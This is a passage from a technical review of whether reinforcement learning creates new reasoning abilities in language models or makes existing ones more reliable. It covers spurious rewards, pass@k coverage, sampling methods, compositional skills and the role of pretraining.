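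Other model families mostly did not improve with random or wrong rewards. Olmo2-7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong ones. The effect was also much weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2024, coin-toss rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards clearly helped most, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

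Random rewards should teach a model nothing, because they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the effect of training on them to GRPO's clipping, which stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.85 and the clipping limit is 20%, the lower limit is 0.68 and the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. When random updates carry the token below 0.68, clipping blocks further pushes down but allows pushes up. The upper limit never applies, so the token's probability rises on average. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which can be reached, so the effects of clipping roughly cancel. Training on random rewards therefore makes a model do more of what it was already likely to do.

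When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a simple choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option the model initially favoured, while the older REINFORCE algorithm did not.

This bias can amplify a useful tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is to write Python code when answering. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it, and was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Without this training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than 21 points.

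Wu and colleagues dispute the role of code. They think clipping helps Qwen retrieve memorised answers, which also start out with high probabilities, and they note that random rewards gave no reliable gain on their fresh arithmetic problems. That test doesn't quite separate the two explanations. A long calculation contains many tokens the model predicts with low confidence, so clipping would have less effect there even if Qwen had memorised nothing. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory account with a study of the model's internal layers, but its method counts every question that changes from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of its conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its authors believe Qwen had never seen. It reports that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are and do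 not exploit any information in the reward.

On either account, the model had the ability before training, and little was needed to elicit it. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that such gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

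### Which gains survive

The run with correct rewards still did best, finishing at 78.5% on MATH-500, 7.7 points above the run with coin-toss rewards. The untrained model scored 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare question and 64.3% when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it, which would put the gain over the untrained model at 9.5 or 14.2 points. The tests differ in their details, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that between a quarter and a half of the reported 29 points came from learning what makes an answer correct.

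The next table shows how some well-known models scored when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them all the same way, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. Open-RS2 comes from reinforcement learning on the same distilled model as DeepScaleR. OpenThinker-7B comes from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
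|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 14.0% | 0.0% → 4.3% | 64.6% → 77.9% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| Open-RS2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% → 31.3% | 22.3% → 22.7% | 84.9% → 84.1% |
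| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% | 77.1% → 88.3% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain holds up best among those from reinforcement learning on a base model. Its baseline was measured fairly, and it gained nearly as much on AIME 2025, which Qwen had not memorised, as on AIME 2024. Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 disappears on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each exam, over three times the standard error from random seeds, whereas Open-RS2's gains are smaller than that error. Gains from fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces also hold up well. OpenThinker gained over 18 points on each exam.

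Limozin and colleagues found another gain that held up when they repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from scratch with three seeds. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reinforcement learning stage added 4.8 points to the average, many times the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added 9.8 points. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME 2024 is far too large to be noise, though we can't rule out that memorization of the exam's problems contributed to it.

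Anyone measuring a post-training gain should find the best prompt, temperature and length limit for the starting checkpoint and the trained model separately, then grade both by the same rules. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and publishing the models' full outputs so that others can check the grading. The test problems should be newer than the starting checkpoint's training data, or freshly generated. Shao and colleagues advise testing a method on more than one model family and repeating the training with random or format-only rewards, to see how much of the gain depends on a correct reward signal.

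The test must also have enough questions to distinguish a real gain from chance. If two models score around 50% and each answers a separate set of questions once, a 5-point difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with about 770 questions per model, or about 26 years of AIME exams. Using the same questions for both models and averaging many runs reduces the number needed, but a 5-point difference on a single year's exam is still weak evidence.

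## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. But the base model has the higher average when each model gets 35 or more attempts per problem. With 128 attempts, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first, for an average of 50%.

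Almost all the gains described so far are in pass@1. Even those that survive careful retesting don't show whether training enabled the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers call the second effect sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce.

### Base models given many attempts

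Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in models that other groups had trained. For mathematics, they compared Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, and the SimpleRL-Zoo versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with their base models. They also tested programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems that include pictures, all trained from checkpoints that had already been through some post-training. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

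The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting checkpoint had missed, but missed four that the checkpoint had solved.

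To see how the gap develops, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

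Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while coverage barely fell. After that, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. With 128 problems per step, the model had practised each training problem about 29 times by the end. Some of the drop in coverage may come from that repetition.

Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage. The team also measured perplexity,

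PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of an answer. Perplexity is low when a model finds each token of a text probable. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so they were the kind of answer it already tended to write. This test covered only two problems, however.

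By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's reasoning traces, scored well above that base model at every number of attempts. Distillation can train a student model on a teacher's solutions that the student would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only choose among the student's own attempts.

The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025. In their slides for the talk, Yue and colleagues say their conclusion also held in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model trained purely with reinforcement learning.

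*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines the problems that training fixed. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose its most probable token, it got 29 grade-school problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 random samples per problem.

### Sharpening a model without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar scores. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Where p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer x, they sample answers in proportion to

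p(x)^α,

with α set to 4. Raising the probabilities to a power makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. The first beginning leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. If α is 2, Karan and Du's method gives the first beginning a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first. Low-temperature sampling squares each beginning's total probability, 0.4 and 0.6, so it favours the second. Karan and Du's method can therefore favour a beginning that leads to one likely answer over a beginning that leads to several less likely ones.

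There are too many possible answers to calculate these weights exactly, so the two researchers use an approximation called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The software picks a random position in the answer so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. The more probable the new version is under the base model, the more likely the software is to keep it. The software does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, without checking whether any answer is correct.

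The next table gives single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. The last row is for the same base model after GRPO on competition mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
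| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone gave two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, and Karan and Du's method gave almost seven-eighths. Unlike GRPO, their method also kept the base model's coverage over many attempts. It generates about nine times as many tokens per answer, so it shifts compute from training to use.

Karan and Du's sampling method works only when correct answers are already among the model's most probable ones. Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems, so that benchmark suits the method especially well. Karan and Du also capped answers at 3,072 tokens, far below the length that R1-Zero's reasoning later reached. Their result explains gains as large as those from short GRPO runs, but it doesn't show that sampling alone could have matched R1-Zero's much larger gain on AIME.

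### The same test on agents

Pretraining data is full of mathematics and code, so base models might have unusually wide coverage in those areas. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested tasks that require a model to use tools over many turns, which are much rarer on the web. It compared 14 base models with the post-trained versions released by their developers. The models have 3 to 35 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

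The three benchmarks were BFCL, which tests function calls over several turns; ACEBench, which tests tool use more broadly; and WebShop, where a model must find and buy a product matching a description in a simulated online shop. The base models got a simple harness that listed the available tools, explained how to call them and stopped a model when it began to invent a tool's reply. On BFCL, this harness raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%.

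With 128 attempts per task, the base version of gemma-4-31B completed over 85% of the WebShop tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. The base model succeeded every time on none of the tasks and failed every time on 12.4%. The post-trained model succeeded every time on 26.0% and failed every time on 44.0%. Post-training increased both the share of tasks the model always completed and the share it never completed, as in the two-problem example.

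Larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their post-trained versions. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model needed about three attempts to catch up, while the smallest had not caught up after 128.

The "tax" in the title measures how much less a model benefits from retries after post-training. For a budget of K attempts, Oh and colleagues calculate

S(K) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1),

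where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1, and subtract the post-trained model's S from the base model's. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks at every number of attempts. For example, a base model might climb from 10% at one attempt to 60% at 128, while a post-trained model scores 70% at one attempt and never improves. The figure of 36 in 42 therefore shows that retries usually help less after post-training, and only the underlying curves show where coverage fell.

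The set-up also favours the base models in two ways. First, Oh and colleagues turned off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before acting, for every post-trained model that had it. They did this to compare fairly with models that lack the mode and to avoid giving one side more computation per attempt. When they turned it back on for two large models on BFCL, the post-trained scores rose, but the base models still caught up when given many attempts. They report no such check for WebShop, where gemma-4-31B's difference was so large. Second, they chose benchmarks on which both kinds of model had some success, so the results underrepresent tasks that a base model can never do, where post-training would have the most to add.

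The developers of these models don't fully disclose their post-training, so the comparison can't separate reinforcement learning from fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment that isolates reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training with a sampler that raises the temperature on problems the model keeps failing and lowers it on easy ones. Pass@1 reached 61.1%, and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%. A good part of the loss in the first run therefore came from how the training sampled attempts.

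### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

The longest run in Yue and colleagues' experiments lasted 450 steps. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this kind of training stops too early. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the method, lists the changes that kept training stable. The software regularly replaces the reference copy used for the drift penalty, so that the penalty doesn't permanently tie the model to its starting point. It also skips problems on which every attempt gets the same score, and it sets separate clipping limits for increases and decreases, which lets improbable tokens gain probability faster.

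*ProRL* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 in logic puzzles. According to the abstract, the trained models beat their starting points across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on tasks the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. The size of the improvement depended strongly on how good the starting model was at the task and how long training lasted.

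A gain of 54.8 points is possible only if the starting score was below about 45%, so DeepSeek's distillation had left plenty of room for improvement on the logic puzzles. Unfamiliar answer formats may explain some of the low start, as they did for base models on MATH-500, but a model with only a format problem would normally get at least a few of many attempts right. In a later post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA says that progress stalled and sometimes reversed after thousands of steps, and proposes sampling more attempts per problem.

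ProRL can't show exactly what the model knew beforehand, because nobody outside DeepSeek and Alibaba can inspect all the earlier training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem with invented skills. Each skill is a function that changes a string in a fixed way. For example, one might reverse the string, and another might move each letter one place along the alphabet. Applying both in turn converts "abc" to "cba" and then to "dcb". *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the task, counts 24 such functions.

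*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The ability carried over to harder combinations and to other kinds of problem. According to a summary on the paper's page, the trained model's lead shrinks with more attempts on easy problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but widens on hard ones. An average over a benchmark of mostly easy problems would hide the widening lead.

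Other attempts to teach models to combine skills have been less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), mathematics models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems did not help when the model had been trained only on single sub-problems. After fine-tuning on some two-part examples, the same reinforcement learning worked, and the improvement extended to longer chains.

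*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on worked examples of combined functions raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Reinforcement learning seems able to extend a model's skill at combining things only once the model gets some combinations right, because otherwise there are too few correct answers to reward.

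Cai and colleagues built a method around this requirement. They first give a model 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve at all, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20. They then train it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that enough are hard but solvable. They run the procedure three times, with new measurements each time.

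The method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints, averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method used about 60 teacher-written solutions per model, far too few to teach the test material directly. Even so, the new reasoning may have come from the teacher, and reinforcement learning may have spread it to other problems. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends coverage, and suggests that a very small amount of distillation can be enough.

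Cursor's experience is the main evidence from a commercial product. The company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, fine-tuned it briefly, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that the average score and the best score among K attempts rose together on tasks held out from training. The K2 Team saw a similar rise in both measures on office work.

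Cursor never trained on the same task twice, while Yue and colleagues' model went over its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Fresh tasks may make it harder for a model to settle on one memorised approach to each problem. Cursor measured change from the start of reinforcement learning, whereas Oh and colleagues measured change from the base model, so their figures include any coverage lost in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise coverage after fine-tuning and still leave it below the base model's.

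### Why a final-answer reward can run out

A theorem in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, ICML 2026) makes the limit more precise. It concerns answers with N steps, each with k options, only one of which is right. The reward comes at the end and is 1 only if every step is right.

Suppose an answer has 20 steps. If a base model picks the right option 80% of the time at each step, the complete answer is right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. Training will find a success fairly soon and can build on it. If the model is right only 20% of the time at each step, the probability falls to 0.2²⁰, and the first success takes about 95 trillion attempts on average. Every failure before that earns the same reward of 0. At 20% accuracy, each added step multiplies the expected number of attempts by five, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the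 answer.

For problems on which the base model's chance of success is at least α, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that reinforcement learning can reduce the error rate to ε using a number of reward checks that grows roughly as

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the right option stands out from the wrong ones. This is affordable as long as α isn't tiny. To bring the error rate over a whole set of problems below 5%, though, training has to succeed on some of the hardest 5%, so the base model's chance on those problems determines the cost. If the base model does no better there than random guessing, the cost can grow as fast as kᴺ. They call this the base model barrier.

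Rewarding every step removes the exponential growth in the number of attempts needed. In the example, a model that gets each step right 20% of the time finds the correct first step after about five tries, and moves on to the second once a checker confirms it. All 20 steps take about 100 checks. The base model needs only a reasonable chance of continuing correctly from a correct beginning, even if it has no chance of writing the whole answer at once. In a simulation, success rates that started near zero stayed there with final-answer rewards but rose with step-level rewards.

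The proof covers the worst case in a simplified model, where training adjusts only a final linear layer and each problem has exactly one acceptable answer. Real problems often resemble each other, so learning to solve easier ones can raise a model's chances on harder ones it has never solved, as happened with Yuan and colleagues' model. For step-level rewards, the theorem also assumes a checker that never mistakes a bad partial solution for a good one. Judging whether a partial solution is on the right track is much harder than comparing a final answer with a reference, which a program can do.

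As a check on a real model, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500. The post-trained model did better on most problems, but both models failed completely on the hardest ones.

### Lucky answers and rare successes

Critics of these pass@k comparisons point out that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

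Yue and colleagues tested in two ways whether lucky guesses explained the base model's results. They removed the 12 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes guess without writing out any reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. They also read every correct solution to the problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to five such problems on AIME, and the trained model to four. On grade-school problems, the counts were 24 and 23. Luck therefore accounts for few of the base model's successes on hard problems. But when only sound solutions count, the base model leads by just one problem in each set, which is too little to show that it can solve a wider range of problems.

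The programming and agent results are stronger evidence here. A program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and a purchase in WebShop succeeds only if the product matches the description completely.

A more practical objection is that most people can't use an ability that rarely works. Yue and colleagues found some of their examples of good reasoning on AIME by searching through 2,048 answers to a single problem, which they could do because they knew the correct answer. A user who doesn't know it can't do the same, and choosing the most common answer makes things worse if the model usually makes the same mistake. For that user, raising the success rate from 0.05% to 50% in practice creates a new ability.

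When a reliable checker exists, such as a test suite or a program that verifies proofs, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can be more useful than a trained model that never solves it, if the user can run that many attempts. Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, also matters to developers who plan further training, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Training hard on a narrow set of problems may leave fewer of those successes for the next project to reinforce.

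### When each side is right

Reinforcement learning is better described as making existing abilities reliable than as creating new ones when the base model already solves the test problems occasionally, the training is short or repeats a small set of problems, and the only feedback is on the final answer. Most of the 2025 replications on Qwen meet these conditions. In such cases, a developer should expect the model to become much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but to solve few or no problems that the base model couldn't.

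Training is more likely to extend what a model can do when the model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, and when some of the training problems are easy enough for it to solve by chance. The two views then partly describe the same process. If a task has eight steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 100 million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it completes the task 43% of the time. The base model would not have solved the task in any realistic number of attempts, yet training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the whole task.

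Long training on fresh tasks, a few examples from a teacher, and reliable feedback on intermediate steps each make reinforcement learning more likely to create new abilities, because they give the model successes to learn from that it would otherwise lack.

There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning helps open models find kinds of solutions unlike any they have practised. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained model could combine separately learned skills on problems where it had scored near zero before training, but it still scored near zero on special cases that required a different approach, such as perfectly repeating paths. The models in OMEGA (2025) also stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy. ProRL, however, claims that longer training produced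 new strategies.

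## How far does pretraining set the limit?

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, so a better base should give a better result. It is less clear how much better, and whether later training can make up for a weak base. Yang takes the strictest view, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Experiments on public models can't settle this, because outsiders rarely know everything in the pretraining data and can't repeat the run with some of it removed. Several groups have therefore pretrained small models of their own so they could vary both pretraining and post-training.

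### An experiment with chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose chess because recorded games are plentiful and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with reasoning traces. Each trace is written entirely in chess moves. It lists several ways the game might continue and ends with the solution. Finally, they applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

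The team tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The main predictor of the final score was pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts games it hasn't seen. Ranking the checkpoints by loss gave almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by their score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 to −0.99. The match was closest at the largest amounts of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues summarise the results as

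R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R is pass@1 on the puzzles, L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at the reference amount. The factor g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. It rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of T, and model size had a weaker effect.

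Under this formula, a weaker base model falls further behind as both get more reinforcement learning. Suppose one model scores 30% after a little reinforcement learning and gains 8 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while another, pretrained on fewer tokens, scores 25% and gains 5. After a thousandfold increase, they score 54% and 40%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 14. To reach 54%, the second model would need about 630 times as much compute as the first. The formula holds only while scores are climbing steadily, since no score can pass 100%.

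Shen and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That share may not keep rising with larger budgets. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical analysis that also includes supervised fine-tuning, it rises at first and then falls. A developer who downloads a base model doesn't face this choice, because the pretraining is already done.

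These shares are the best for pass@1. In the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly flat and sometimes lowered it slightly, while spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found in public models.

In chess, the team could also see how training changed the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. These gains and losses partly cancel, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

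Shen and colleagues describe the rare correct moves as nearly absent before reinforcement learning. That may overstate the change, because a move with a probability of 4% has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples. Some of the moves may have been far rarer, but the 5% cutoff doesn't separate those from moves the model would have found in a few dozen tries.

To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, the team pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints from that run. Again, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher final scores, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. Longer pretraining on this corpus also gave the model more practice in mathematics, the subject of the test, so the result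 may be weaker for a general corpus.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar experiment with another model of that size, and shows how soon reinforcement learning can start to work. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the score on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18% in the best of four runs, though others at this stage didn't improve at all. From about 10 billion tokens the results were stable, and reinforcement learning alone did as well on these problems as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On competition problems it added 5 to 10 points, but it didn't match fine-tuning on worked solutions at any checkpoint. The model evidently learned things from the solutions that it didn't discover through its own attempts.

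### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

The chess researchers varied the amount of pretraining, whereas Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied its content in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Their software generates arithmetic word problems from a graph of quantities that depend on one another. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can become a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

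On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve given enough attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the improvement extended to problems with as many as 20 operations. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, did not bring these gains. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many, then choosing again as it improves.

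Next they tested whether skills carry over to an unfamiliar setting. They pretrained models on problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, plus a small number of two-operation problems set in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems there. The 1% threshold comes from a small artificial corpus, so it doesn't indicate how much data a public model would need. But the experiment shows that a modest gap in pretraining can block later reinforcement learning, and that a little data may be enough to prevent this.

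The gap can also be filled after the original run. In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the model pretrained on 2 to 10 operations and divided a fixed training budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations. To compare the two, they counted each reinforcement learning problem, with its six attempts, as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Using a fifth of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 at 11 to 14 operations, but the hardest problems needed a much larger share.

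Anyone with a model's weights can do this kind of mid-training, so a developer working from a fixed base could get the same benefit. Choosing the data would be harder, though, because Zhang and colleagues knew exactly what their model had been trained on, and developers usually don't know this about a public model.

### Improving the base after its release

Cursor ran a comparable test on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight programming model of practical size. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor gave three copies of the model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then a little supervised fine-tuning and an identical run of reinforcement learning. Copies with lower loss after fine-tuning reached higher reward after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Three versions of one model are a small sample, and Cursor measured reward on its own programming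 tasks. Still, the relationship matches the one in the chess study, and Cursor improved the reinforcement learning result by further pretraining a model whose original pretraining was over.

There is also some evidence that such a head start lasts. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and kept its lead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The run was too short to show whether mid-training lets reinforcement learning add more.

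Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, are less optimistic about repairing a base model later. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the tokens for three of the models, and the fourth got none. They then fine-tuned all four on reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning. The three models' lead grew at each stage and reached 19% on the hardest benchmarks, and heavier fine-tuning did not let the fourth catch up. The researchers conclude that pretraining choices dictate the final ceiling. But a stricter test would give the fourth model as much reasoning data, 200 billion tokens, in mid-training, a stage their experiment skipped.

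Pretraining loss is also a less general guide than the chess results suggest. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025) argues from theory that post-training depends on how much probability a model gives to good answers, and that loss can predict this poorly. Loss works well for comparing checkpoints of similar models on the same data, as in chess, but a model can have low loss and still lack a skill.

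In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens, and asked them a simple two-step question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then linked three more people to them, for example by saying that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing would score 33%. Nearly all the models scored close to that, and the best reached only about 50%, even though the models did well on standard benchmarks.

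Teaching such a skill later can take a lot of training. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics did not learn to correct its own mistakes unless fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. By contrast, Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million tokens to give Llama the habits it lacked for Countdown.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes a distinction that may explain the difference. It separates a model's ability to carry out each step of a task from its ability to occasionally produce a whole solution. If a model can do both, ordinary reinforcement learning should work. If it knows the steps but never puts them together, it first needs help combining them, such as worked examples or easier problems. If it lacks the steps themselves, it needs more supervised training or mid-training. Llama had probably seen many examples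 on the web of people checking and correcting their work, so a reminder was enough for it, but not for the model that had seen only error-free solutions.

### How little information is enough

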